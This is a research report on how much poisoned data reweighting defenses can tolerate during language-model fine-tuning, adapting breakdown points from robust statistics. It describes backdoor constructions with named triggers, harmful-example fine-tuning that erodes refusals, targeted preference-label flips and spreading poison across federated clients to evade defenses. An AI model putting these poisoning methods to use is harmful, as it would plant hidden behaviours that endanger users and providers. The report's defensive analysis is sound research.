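# Breakdown Points of Data-Reweighting Defenses Against Poisoned Fine-Tuning Sets

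## Fine-tuning on data that may be poisoned

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. The new training set is much smaller, often a few thousand examples or fewer, and it teaches the model a task, a tone, or rules such as which requests to refuse. The people who run the fine-tuning rarely write all of that data themselves. If an adversary wrote some of it, the model learns from those examples too. An example that the adversary has added or altered is poisoned, and every other example is clean. The contamination fraction, ε, is the poisoned share of the set.

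Reweighting defenses reduce the weight of suspect examples in training, sometimes to zero. The question of how much poison such a defense can tolerate resembles an old one in robust statistics, the study of estimates from partly corrupted data. Statisticians measure tolerance by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of contaminated data at which some choice of contamination can make the estimate arbitrarily bad.

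### How training uses each example

In supervised fine-tuning an example is a pair, a prompt and the completion that the model should give. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) of the completion, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss of example i adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

ℓ_i(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

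Here θ stands for all the model's parameters. Suppose a completion has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is 0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30, or 3.10, and most of it comes from the improbable last token. A completion that the model would almost never produce has a high loss, so a harmful answer tends to have an unusually high loss under a model that has learned to refuse.

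Training lowers the sum of these losses by gradient steps. The gradient ∇ℓ_i(θ) is the direction in which the loss of example i rises fastest, so training moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Each step normally uses a small batch of B examples and a step size η, the learning rate:

θ ← θ − (η/B) Σ ∇ℓ_i(θ)

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defense for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, splits this sum into a part over benign examples and a part over harmful ones. Plain fine-tuning adds the two parts without distinguishing between them. The paper's standard experiment makes 20 passes over 1,000 examples, so each poisoned example contributes to 20 parameter updates. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also uses 20 passes, because by then the fine-tuning loss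 has fallen almost to zero, which means the model has fitted nearly everything in the set.

A reweighting defense puts a weight w_i in front of each gradient:

θ ← θ − η Σ w_i ∇ℓ_i(θ)

When every w_i equals 1/B, this is ordinary fine-tuning. Filtering is the case where each weight, before any rescaling, is either 0 or 1. Removing an example has the same effect on the update as giving it a weight of zero, so one analysis can cover both methods that remove suspicious samples from the training set and methods that reduce the effect of poison during optimization. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) puts these in different classes, which makes sense as engineering. The weights can also change during training, as in the method of Nguyen and colleagues, which recomputes them at every step from the current state of the model.

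### Who can poison a fine-tuning set

The most studied source of poisoned data is the customer of a fine-tuning service, who uploads a dataset for the provider to train its own model on and then uses the result. In Huang and colleagues' threat model, the customer controls only the data, while the provider controls the training algorithm and its settings and may filter or modify the upload. Huang and colleagues think the customer more often does harm by accident, for example by collecting chat logs without noticing what is in them. But a customer could also poison a model deliberately, to draw harmful answers out of it and expose the provider, on whose servers it runs, to legal liability.

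Much of this research uses OpenAI's fine-tuning service as its example, and that service is closing. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI barred organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job from starting one, and its remaining customers will be unable to create new jobs from January 6, 2027. Other companies still offer fine-tuning. *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless model customization for Gemma 4 models* (2026) describes a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, that lets customers run supervised fine-tuning on their own data for Gemma 4 and for models from the Qwen, Llama, gpt-oss and DeepSeek families, among others.

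Poisoned examples can enter a fine-tuning set through contractors, public collections, user prompts and scraped web text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that fine-tuning data often comes from external contractors and that an adversary could become one, though researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of tampering with the public web. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) notes that one large academic collection of training tasks invites submissions from anyone, and that developers also train on the prompts their users type. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes an actor who knows roughly how developers gather web pages and posts harmful content where they are likely to collect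 it. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) treats such manipulation of online sources as a serious threat to fine-tuned models.

These adversaries differ in how large they can make ε. A contractor or a web author usually supplies a small part of the set. A customer supplies all of it and can poison any fraction of it, up to ε = 1, where there are no clean examples left to weight.

### A general loss of safety

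Some poisoned data is meant to make the model comply with harmful requests in general. Each poisoned example pairs a harmful question with a helpful answer, and the damage extends to questions outside the training set. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful examples, its loss on harmful examples it had never seen also fell.

The usual measure is the harmful score, the percentage of a model's answers to harmful prompts that a classifier judges unsafe. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, measured it with no defense in the fine-tuning stage. They first trained Llama-2-7B, an open model, to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, most of them from a task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. The harmful score was 1.3 with no poison, 21.9 when 5% of the examples were harmful,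 33.7 at 10% and 61.7 at 20%. Accuracy on the sentiment task stayed at about 93% with 10% and 20% poison, so a customer or provider who checked only the task would not have noticed the rise in unsafe answers.

Harmful scores are much safer to compare within one paper than across papers. Nguyen and colleagues measured 36.3 and Hu and colleagues measured 61.7 for nominally the same attack (the same model and task, 1,000 examples, 20% poison, no defense in the fine-tuning stage). The two groups used different batch sizes and test prompts and had trained the model to refuse in different ways beforehand, and any of these differences could account for part of the gap. Other papers depart further from the definition. Some have GPT-4 grade each answer on a five-point scale, and some search the answer for set phrases.

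Several groups whose work Huang and colleagues review found that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can also weaken a model's refusals. Reweighting is poorly suited to preventing this damage because ε is zero and there are no poisoned examples to down-weight.

### A backdoor

A backdoor is a learned behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature the adversary has chosen. On other inputs the model behaves normally, as the adversary intends, so that ordinary testing will miss the backdoor.

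The trigger can be a name or a date. Wan and colleagues planted 100 poisoned examples in a training set for classification tasks to make the model treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. A three-billion-parameter model trained for ten passes then mislabeled 92.8% of negative test inputs that contained the name, while its accuracy on regular inputs did not change. Bowen and colleagues built a dataset that teaches a model to write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and to insert a security hole when the year is 2025.

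Souly and colleagues show how an adversary can plant a backdoor while keeping the model's ordinary behavior intact. Each poisoned example is a harmful question followed by a trigger and then a harmful answer. The training set also contains an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger, each followed by a refusal. These refusals are clean examples by any reasonable test, but they teach the model to comply only when the trigger is present.

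Three numbers describe the outcome in their experiments. The attack success rate is the percentage of triggered inputs on which the backdoored behavior appears. Clean accuracy is the percentage of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves as it should, and near-trigger accuracy is the same percentage for inputs containing a phrase similar to the trigger. An adversary wants all three to be high. Some papers on the general loss of safety use "attack success rate" for what this report calls the harmful score.

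A defense that works against an attack on safety in general may do little against a backdoor. The general attack puts many openly harmful answers into the fine-tuning set, and a provider can test for it by asking the fine-tuned model harmful questions. The examples that create a backdoor may look nearly ordinary, and a provider who does not know the trigger has no obvious test to run.

### What the weights depend on

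A defender who knew which examples were poisoned could simply give them weight 0 and the rest weight 1. In practice, defenses rely on a measurable proxy for poisoning, and they fall into three families according to what they measure.

An example's loss takes the least compute to measure. Wan and colleagues train a model briefly on the suspect set, rank the examples by loss and discard the highest-loss ones, on the theory that mislabeled poison is hard to fit. Nguyen and colleagues compare two losses for each prompt to calculate how much more probable the given completion is than a stock refusal under the model. They convert these scores into weights that sum to 1 within the batch. With the formula's temperature set to 1, an example that scores 2 points lower than another gets about a seventh of its weight. A model that still refuses harmful requests will give harmful examples low scores,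 so the method depends on the model staying safe while it trains.

Another family of methods uses each example's gradient or its representation, the list of numbers the model computes internally when it reads the example. Loss is a single number, whereas a gradient or representation has thousands of components or more. Poisoned examples with a common purpose may point in a common direction even when no single one looks odd. Huang and colleagues recommend that future researchers treat harmful examples as outliers among the representations of benign ones and apply the best available outlier detection methods.

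The last family needs a trusted set, a small collection of examples from outside the suspect data that the defender knows to be clean. *SEAL* (2024) uses one to learn a data selector by bilevel optimization, in which an inner problem trains the model on the weighted data and an outer problem adjusts the weights until the resulting model performs well on the trusted examples. The defender then keeps a chosen percentage of the data. Hu and colleagues instead train on the trusted set and the weighted suspect set together, and lower the weight of any suspect example whose loss stays above the weighted average. This rule uses the loss, but it belongs in this family because the model that produces the loss is also trained on the trusted set. By default, their trusted set holds 1,000 harmful prompts with safe answers, as many examples as the suspect set.

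### Effective contamination

All three families produce weights, so one quantity can describe what any of them achieves. Effective contamination is the share of total training weight that poisoned examples hold after reweighting. Let every example start with a weight of 1, and suppose the defense keeps a share r_p of the poison's weight and a share r_c of the clean weight. Out of n examples, the poison held εn and now holds εn·r_p. The clean examples held (1 − ε)n and now hold (1 − ε)n·r_c. Dividing the poison's weight by the total, n cancels:

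effective contamination = ε r_p / (ε r_p + (1 − ε) r_c)

Suppose a set contains 10% poison, and a defense removes 80% of the poison's weight and 10% of the clean weight, so that ε = 0.1, r_p = 0.2 and r_c = 0.9. The poison's share of the remaining weight is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.81), or about 2.4%. If the defense also removes 80% of the clean weight, so that r_p = r_c = 0.2, the share is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.18), which is still 10%. Whenever r_p = r_c, the two factors cancel and the poison's share stays the same, regardless of how much weight the defense removes.

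Reweighting multiplies the odds of poison to clean data, initially ε/(1 − ε), by r_p/r_c, so only that ratio matters. To reduce poison from 10% to 1%, a defense needs an r_c eleven times its r_p. The defense in the example, whose r_c is 4.5 times its r_p, reduces 50% poison to 18% and 90% poison to 67%.

After two passes of training, Wan and colleagues could remove half of the poison by discarding the 6.3% of the set with the highest loss. Since r_p is then 0.5 and 93.7% of the set remains, effective contamination falls to 0.5/0.937 of its old value, or a little over half. When they measured the loss after six passes, the model had largely fitted the poison, and removing half of it meant discarding 53.2% of the set. Effective contamination then rises by about 7%, because the filter removes a slightly larger share of the clean examples than of the poisoned ones.

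An example's influence also depends on its gradient. The update multiplies each example's weight by its gradient, so poison with 2.4% of the weight can cause much more than 2.4% of the change to the model if its gradients are unusually large. Nguyen and colleagues therefore first prepare the model so that harmful examples produce small gradients, then give those examples small weights.

The formula also takes r_p and r_c as given, but an adversary has an incentive to change them and can do so, because the weights are computed from data that the adversary partly wrote. As ε grows, the poisoned examples increasingly influence which losses count as high and which gradients count as typical, until the clean examples may be the ones that look like outliers. How large can ε become before that happens, for each family of weights? Robust statistics has exact answers for simple estimators such as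 the median, which withstands any contamination below one half. Do similar limits apply to a language model trained by gradient descent until it fits every example, including the poisoned ones?

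## What the adversary is allowed to change

A contamination model defines what the adversary may change and what it knows at the time. A proof that a defense tolerates some fraction ε of poisoned data holds only under a particular contamination model. For example, if two adversaries each control 5% of the data, one that reads the whole training set before deciding which examples to rewrite can use its share much more precisely than one that posts text on the web and hopes that a developer collects it. Most contamination models start from a distribution P that produces the clean examples independently.

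### Adding examples without seeing the rest

In the model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, each training example comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from another distribution Q with probability ε:

P′ = (1 − ε)P + εQ

The adversary chooses Q. It may know P and the defender's algorithm when it does so, as Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, but it does not see which clean examples are drawn. The number of poisoned examples also varies by chance. In a set of 1,000 with ε = 0.1, it will usually be between 80 and 120.

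Huber's adversary can only add examples, so every possible example x keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its original probability, or P′(x) ≥ (1 − ε)P(x). If refusals make up 20% of the clean data and ε is 0.1, they still make up at least 18% of the contaminated data on average. Someone who posts harmful pages where developers are likely to scrape them roughly fits this description.

Huber's model fits a contributor to a crowdsourced dataset less exactly, because it requires the poisoned examples to be independent of each other. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies a contributor who wants the finished model to reveal other people's training questions. The contributor knows the domain, such as math or code, but has not seen the other submissions, and plans 100 records as a group, choosing topics so that their influence spreads. A slightly stronger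 version of Huber's model, which statisticians call oblivious contamination, lets the adversary coordinate its examples but requires it to commit to them before the clean ones are drawn. Furukawa and Oprea also test a weaker contributor who controls only the prompts, while the provider's own chatbot writes the answers.

### Removing examples

Subtractive contamination reverses Huber's inequality, so that P′(x) ≤ (1 + ε)P(x). *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) shows that this amounts to selective censoring. The adversary chooses each example's probability of survival based on its content, but at least 1/(1 + ε) of the data must survive overall. With ε = 0.25, it can delete a fifth of the data, which could include every refusal if refusals make up a fifth of the examples.

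A data vendor who quietly drops refusals would be an adversary of this kind. The remaining data contains no poisoned examples to down-weight, but a reweighting defense could give more weight to any refusals that are left.

The total-variation model lets the adversary both add and remove data. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The adversary may replace P with any P′ within distance ε of it. For example, someone who writes the script that generates and selects training examples could write it to suppress some refusals and produce harmful answers in their place.

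### Seeing the data first

Under strong contamination, as defined in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019), the adversary inspects all n examples drawn from P, removes up to εn of them and replaces those with anything it likes. A contractor who can see and edit colleagues' work fits this model, and could find the few refusals that cover one dangerous subject and overwrite exactly those. Learning theorists study a similar model called nasty noise, which is a stronger version of the older malicious-error model behind one of the classical limits on learning.

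Papers sometimes mislabel their contamination model. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, say they use Huber's model, but their attacker inspects the dataset and then modifies up to a fraction ε of it, which is strong contamination.

Seeing the clean data apparently helps the adversary very little in many estimation problems. For example, estimating the mean of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution takes about the same number of examples either way. Canonne and colleagues found an exception in a related problem, deciding whether the mean is zero or at least some distance from it. When the data have very many dimensions, an adversary who sees the sample raises the number of examples needed by a factor of roughly 1/ε, or a hundredfold at ε = 1%. There is strong evidence that this gap disappears for algorithms fast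 enough to use. For discrete data, which include text, *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) shows that the increase is at most polynomial, which could still be large. Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping training data secret could be a partial defense where the gap exists. Keeping contractors from reading each other's work would take a provider little effort, so it seems worth doing even if the benefit for language models is unknown.

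### Ordering the models

For the same ε, a total variation adversary can do everything that Huber's adversary or the subtractive adversary can. Neither of those two can do everything the other can, because Huber's can only add data and the subtractive one can only delete it. A strong-contamination adversary can imitate all three, apart from the chance variation in how many examples are poisoned.

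The differences are smaller than this ordering suggests, at least when the task is to decide which of two known distributions produced the data, as in Vallinayagam and colleagues' analysis. Up to a constant factor, this task requires no more examples under total-variation contamination at ε than under Huber contamination at 2ε. Letting the adversary see the data helps it no more than a slight increase in ε would.

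They also found that, for some pairs of distributions, a test tuned to a slightly lower ε than the true one does no better than guessing, however much data it has. Many reweighting defenses need an estimate of ε, for example to decide how much of the set to discard. If training behaves at all like this test, a defender should worry more about underestimating ε than about choosing between Huber and total variation.

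### A fixed number of examples

Some adversaries have a budget of m examples and cannot raise it when the dataset grows. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on instruction tuning, inserts a small number of poisoned pairs into a much larger clean set. If the clean set has n₀ examples, adding m poisoned ones gives a set of size n = n₀ + m and

ε = m / (n₀ + m)

If the adversary instead replaces m of the clean examples, the size stays at n₀ and ε = m/n₀. Adding and replacing give nearly the same ε when m is small relative to n₀. Furukawa and Oprea added 100 records to 5,040 clean ones, so ε was 1.95%, and replacement would have made it 1.98%. The difference is substantial at higher levels. With 1,000 clean examples, an adversary reaches 20% by replacing 200 or adding 250, and 50% by replacing 500 or adding 1,000. Replacement takes fewer poisoned examples because each one also removes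 a clean example.

If the number of poisoned records, m, is fixed, their fraction of the dataset, ε, shrinks as the clean set grows. For example, 100 poisoned records are 0.01% of a million. Any guarantee stated in terms of ε therefore makes a larger set look safer. This may be wrong for backdoors, since Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of examples is enough to plant one.

A customer who uploads the whole file has no such budget and can go far beyond the limit of one half that Diakonikolas and Kane place on ε. At ε = 1, Huber's mixture reduces to P′ = Q, so none of the data comes from P. Only the provider can change that, by adding its own examples. If it mixes 1,000 trusted examples into an upload of 1,000 harmful ones, ε falls to one half.

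### Flipping preference labels

Developers also fine-tune models on preference data, where each example has a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response a person preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the other. An adversary who can change only the labels has much less freedom than one who writes text, but swapping a label trains the model to make the rejected response relatively more probable instead.

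Random label flips, such as annotators' mistakes, are a special case of Huber's model. If each label flips with probability ε regardless of content, the data follow (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q is P with every label reversed. An adversary who reads the comparisons and picks which to flip is a restricted case of strong contamination. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes an attacker who looks for the smallest set of flips that brings the trained model close to a target the attacker has chosen.

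The mathematics of a simple model explains why chosen flips do more harm than random ones. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, mainly analyze models whose log-probabilities depend linearly on a list of features, up to normalization. Let v_i be the features of the preferred response in pair i minus those of the other. Flipping that pair changes its gradient by βv_i, where β is a fixed setting of DPO, and the change is the same at every point in training. Flipping a set A of pairs therefore shifts the average gradient by

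(β/n) Σ v_i, summed over the pairs in A

When the flips are random, the parts of the v_i that point in unrelated directions tend to cancel, and what remains mostly weakens the overall training signal from the labels. An adversary can choose pairs whose v_i all point the same way, so the effects of the flips add up. It gains almost nothing from flipping a pair of nearly identical responses, because v_i is then close to zero. Yang and colleagues give the defender only an upper bound on the number of flips and no labels known to be correct.

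### Tokens, examples and contributors

So far ε has been a share of examples. It could also be a share of tokens or of contributors, and the same dataset can have a very different ε under each definition.

Statisticians call the token problem cellwise contamination, in which individual entries of a data table are corrupted rather than whole rows. If each entry is bad independently with probability ε, a row of d entries contains at least one bad entry with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^d. Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026) calculate in *Cellwise Outliers* that 5% bad entries contaminate 51% of rows when d = 14 and 97% when d = 70. By analogy, random changes to 5% of tokens would affect nearly every 70-token completion, so a filter that drops whole examples would have almost no clean ones to keep. A deliberate adversary could affect every completion by changing one token in each, or 1.4% of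 all tokens.

The length of poisoned examples also matters. If 2% of examples are poisoned and each is ten times as long as a clean one, the poisoned examples contain 17% of the tokens, and a loss summed over tokens gives them correspondingly large weight in training. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) defines its poisoning rate per token, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those of papers that count examples.

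Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* that safety should be judged token by token. They compared a fine-tuned model with a safe one and a deliberately unsafe one, and found the largest shift toward the unsafe model in the first few tokens of a response, where a refusal would normally begin. Leaving the first five tokens of every response out of training made the model safer but hurt its general performance, and some later tokens also showed large shifts. A defense that gives each example a single weight cannot reduce the influence of these tokens without also reducing that of the useful ones around them.

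Counting by contributor can help the defender. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) estimates a distribution from batches of data, where a fraction β of the batches may be entirely false. Without the batch labels, an error of about β is unavoidable. With the labels and b examples in each batch, the error can fall to about β/√b, given enough batches and ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The averages of honest batches differ by only about 1/√b, so a false batch must either stay within that range and do little damage or stand out. This relies on honest contributors drawing from nearly the same distribution, and people who write training data for different subjects do not.

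It also relies on most contributors being entirely clean. In federated instruction tuning, organizations called clients each train on their own data and send only the resulting model updates to a server, which combines them. Defenses such as Krum and FreqFed look for clients whose updates seem abnormal. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) considers honest clients who have unknowingly collected some poisoned data. In its main experiment, with ten clients and 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was between 93% and 99.5%, depending on the model, dataset and trigger.

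If 10% of the examples from ten equal-sized clients are poisoned, the poison could fill one client's data or make up 10% of every client's data. The contributor-level ε is 10% in the first case and 100% in the second. Zhao and colleagues found that Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate near zero while fewer than half of the clients held any poison, and failed once affected clients were the majority. This is the familiar majority limit, counted in clients, and an adversary can cross it with a small share of the examples by spreading them widely. The finding is more specific than their claim that existing defenses are "fundamentally ineffective" against spread-out poison.

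### What counts as clean

Benign data that weaken a model's refusals are a hard case for every contamination model. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* describes how to find the most unusual examples in harmless datasets. Fine-tuning on just 100 of them severely damaged the models' safety, and most existing defenses failed to prevent this.

An attacker who does this only chooses which examples to keep and changes none of them. This is an extreme form of subtractive contamination. Keeping 100 examples out of 10,000 deletes 99% of the data, while under the subtractive model with ε below 1, at least half always remains. A customer could also produce a similar file by accident.

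In the theory, clean examples are untampered examples drawn from the distribution that the defender wants the model to learn. Diakonikolas and Kane call this "a distribution of interest", and *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) calls it "the intended distribution". If "clean" meant only untampered, ε would be zero in the accidental case and every guarantee would apply, yet the model would still become unsafe. Looking harmless is no better as a test, since the examples in that case pass it. An innocent file drawn from some other distribution counts as contaminated to the extent that the two distributions differ. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) accordingly lists causes of contamination that range from a curator's errors to deliberate poisoning.

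Under this definition, the defender must choose P, and the provider and the customer may want different ones. A customer may intend a distribution of terse, obedient answers that also erodes refusals. If the provider accepts that distribution as P, a defense that removed all the poison would still leave the model less safe.

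## What counts as breakdown

Classical statistics defines breakdown as the point where contamination can push an estimate beyond any bound. This definition works because most classical estimators return a quantity with no upper limit, such as an average or the slope of a line. A language model's behavior includes no such quantity, so the definition needs to change before it applies to fine-tuning.

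### The statistical definitions

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in a 1968 thesis. *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971) defines it for a sequence of estimators, one for each sample size n. Suppose the clean data follow a distribution P and the adversary may replace P with any Q within distance ε of it. The sequence withstands this if a single bounded region contains its estimates for every such Q, with probability approaching 1 as n grows. The breakdown point is the ε beyond which no such region exists.

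Hampel used the Prohorov distance, under which Q is within ε of P if the adversary can turn one into the other by moving a fraction ε of the data anywhere and the rest by no more than ε. This covers small errors in every value, such as rounding, as well as gross errors in a few. In *Discussion of “Breakdown and Groups” by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) calls the distance "somewhat awkward" and says that simpler models, including Huber's, are often good enough.

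Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, write a version that works with many distances:

ε* = inf { ε > 0 : sup D(T(P), T(Q)) = ∞ }

Here T is the estimator, D measures the distance between two estimates, and the supremum runs over every Q within ε of P. In words, ε* is the smallest amount of contamination at which the worst choice of Q can move the estimate infinitely far.

David Donoho and Peter Huber gave a finite-sample version of the breakdown point in 1983. If the adversary can replace up to k of the n values in a clean sample, the replacement breakdown point is k/n for the smallest k that lets it push the estimate beyond any bound. If the adversary instead adds k values to the sample, the addition breakdown point is k/(n + k) for the smallest k that has the same effect.

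### Three estimators on ten numbers

The sample 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 has a mean of 5. Its median, the average of the two middle values, is also 5, and so is the trimmed mean that drops the two lowest and two highest values and averages the other six.

If the adversary replaces the 8 with 1,008, the mean rises to 105. A large enough false value could raise it to any level, so the mean has a breakdown point of one value in ten, or 1/n for n values.

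The median of ten values stays bounded when four of them are replaced. If the four false values are very large, they are the four highest in the sample, and the two middle values are still genuine. With five replacements, one of the middle values is false, and the adversary can make the median as large as it likes. In general, the median's breakdown point is (n + 1)/2, rounded down and then divided by n.

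The trimmed mean survives two replacements because it discards the two highest values in the sample, but a third huge value would stay in the average. A theorem in the lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) also implies that the trimmed mean survives two replacements. Under the theorem, the j-th smallest of n values stays bounded as long as the adversary replaces at most j − 1 or n − j of them, whichever is smaller. The trimmed mean uses the third to the eighth smallest values, and the most fragile of these, the third and the eighth, each survive only two replacements.

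| Estimator | Breaks by replacement | Breaks by addition | Breakdown point in very large samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 11 (9%) | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, 20% off each end | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 20% |
| Median | 5 of 10 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 50% |

In large samples, the breakdown point of a trimmed mean is the share that it trims from each end. Some sources, including those lecture notes, define the breakdown point as the largest share that an estimator tolerates instead of the smallest share that breaks it. Under that definition, the replacement breakdown points for the same ten numbers are 0, 20% and 40%. The two definitions differ by 1/n, which hardly matters for a fine-tuning set of 1,000 examples.

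### Why a finite error is not enough

Four false values cannot push the median to infinity, but they can shift it a lot. If the adversary replaces the 2, the 4 and both 3s with huge numbers, the median moves from 5 to 7.5, and only one of the ten original values is higher. Under the definition, the median still has not broken down. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion" for the related reason that it ignores how the clean data are distributed.

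The problem is worse in high dimensions. Suppose each example is a list of p numbers, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimator takes the median of each coordinate. If 10% of the examples have extremely large values in every coordinate, each median moves by about 0.14. The estimate is then about 0.14√p from the truth, or 14 when p is 10,000. With n examples and a contaminated fraction ε, the best possible estimators have an error proportional to √(p/n) + ε, so with enough data their error stays near 0.1, up to a constant factor, however large p is. Yet the coordinate-by-coordinate median has a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible.

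Dalalyan and Minasyan (2020), in *All-in-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean*, define a stricter measure, the rate breakdown point. It starts from a target r(n, p, ε) for how large the error may be. Let R(n, p, ε) be the estimator's expected error in the worst case, over all true means and everything the adversary can do. The rate breakdown point is the largest ε* such that, for every ε below ε*, the ratio

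R(n, p, ε) / r(n, p, ε)

stays below some finite bound that holds for all n and p at once. If the target is √(p/n) + ε, the ratio for the coordinate-by-coordinate median grows like √p. Its rate breakdown point is therefore 0. Dalalyan and Minasyan's own estimator, which repeatedly reweights the data, stays within a logarithmic factor of this target up to an ε of about 0.28.

Another reason to prefer the stricter measure is that the ordinary breakdown point is easy to inflate for estimators that need to know ε in advance, as many do. If a method breaks down at 0.1, a statistician can use it whenever ε is below 0.1 and switch to a crude median otherwise. The combination has a breakdown point of 0.5, even though the original method has not improved.

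### Why the definition does not carry over

The harmful score of a language model lies between 0 and 100%, so no amount of poisoned data can push it to infinity. Under the definition in the lecture notes, any statistic that takes values in a closed and bounded range has a breakdown point of 1. Even the harmful score of 61.7% that Hu and colleagues measured with 20% of the data poisoned would not count as breakdown.

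Müller's *Upper and Lower Bounds for Breakdown Points* gives a general definition that covers bounded quantities, in which an estimator also breaks down if contamination can push it arbitrarily close to the edge of its range. Hampel's original definition has the same feature, and Hampel had correlations in mind, which lie between −1 and 1. Applied to a harmful score, this kind of definition gives absurd results. Poison that reduced the score to zero would cause a breakdown, but poison that raised it from 1% to 95% would not if no poison could push it any higher.

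Measuring how far the model's parameters move does not help either, although they have no such limits. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, someone could multiply one matrix in an attention layer by 1,000 and divide the matrix that follows it by 1,000. The parameters would move very far, but every output would stay the same, apart from rounding. A much smaller change in another direction could remove the model's refusals.

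Training also limits how far the parameters can move. Developers commonly cap the length of each gradient at some value c. Under plain gradient descent, T steps at learning rate η then move the parameters by at most ηcT, whatever the data contain, so fine-tuning would never break down by this measure either.

### Rules that ignore the data

High breakdown points can be worthless even for unbounded quantities. An estimator that returns 5 for every dataset never breaks down, because no contamination can change its answer. Davies and Gather argue that comparing breakdown points is useful only among estimators that are equivariant, meaning that they respond in a fixed way to certain changes in the data. For an estimate of location, the natural requirement is that adding c to every value adds c to the estimate:

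T(x₁ + c, …, xₙ + c) = T(x₁, …, xₙ) + c

The mean, the median and the trimmed mean satisfy this equation, but the constant rule does not. Estimators that satisfy it can have a breakdown point of at most about one half, while a breakdown point of 1 is easy to reach without this requirement.

Banning constant rules would not be enough. Davies and Gather construct an estimator for the slope of a line that limits the ordinary least-squares estimate to between −n and n, where n is the sample size. The mean can be capped in the same way. In large samples of clean data the cap almost never matters, so the capped mean converges to the right answer. In the sample of ten numbers, one false value can move it from 5 to 10, which is enough to make it useless, but it never breaks down because no false values can move it outside the range from −10 to 10.

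Hampel does not accept that equivariance is essential to the theory, and objects that this example exploits the gap between finite samples and the limit. The objection seems fair, but another of Davies and Gather's examples is harder to dismiss and closer to how language models learn. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no label from k features. By its natural symmetry, swapping every yes and no should reverse the signs of the coefficients. Swapping twice restores the original labels, so repeated swaps cannot push the coefficients to infinity, and the argument for a limit of one half fails. Davies and Gather add a small penalty on extreme predictions and obtain a breakdown point of 1 − k/n for n examples, which is 99% with 1,000 examples and 10 features.

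An adversary who controls 98% of the labels can teach such a classifier almost anything, even though its coefficients stay finite. Direct preference optimization has the same symmetry, since swapping the two responses in every pair reverses the preferences the model should learn. Equivariance therefore cannot rule out useless procedures here as it does for averages, but requiring a minimum level of usefulness can.

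### A working definition for language models

Hampel thought that "different needs require different definitions" of the breakdown point. For fine-tuning, the simplest definition is the smallest amount of poison that violates a set limit on either harm or usefulness.

Let S be the clean fine-tuning set and S′ any set that the adversary can make from it at contamination fraction ε, under a stated contamination model. The defender trains on S′ with the defense in place. H(S′) is the harm rate of the resulting model and U(S′) is its usefulness, for example its accuracy on the customer's task. Both are averages over training runs, because the order of the examples and other random choices affect the result. Given a harm threshold τ and a usefulness threshold u, the breakdown point is

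ε*(τ, u) = the smallest ε at which some S′ gives H(S′) > τ or U(S′) < u

For attacks on safety in general, H is the harmful score. For a backdoor, H is the attack success rate, which only someone who knows the trigger can measure.

The safety breakdown point is the smallest ε at which some poison pushes harm above τ, and the utility breakdown point is the smallest ε at which some poison pushes usefulness below u. The overall breakdown point is the smaller of the two. The attack that Hu and colleagues tested caused a safety breakdown but no utility breakdown, because accuracy on the sentiment task held steady. An adversary could do the reverse by adding refusals of harmless questions, since a model that learned to refuse everything would have a harmful score of zero but be useless.

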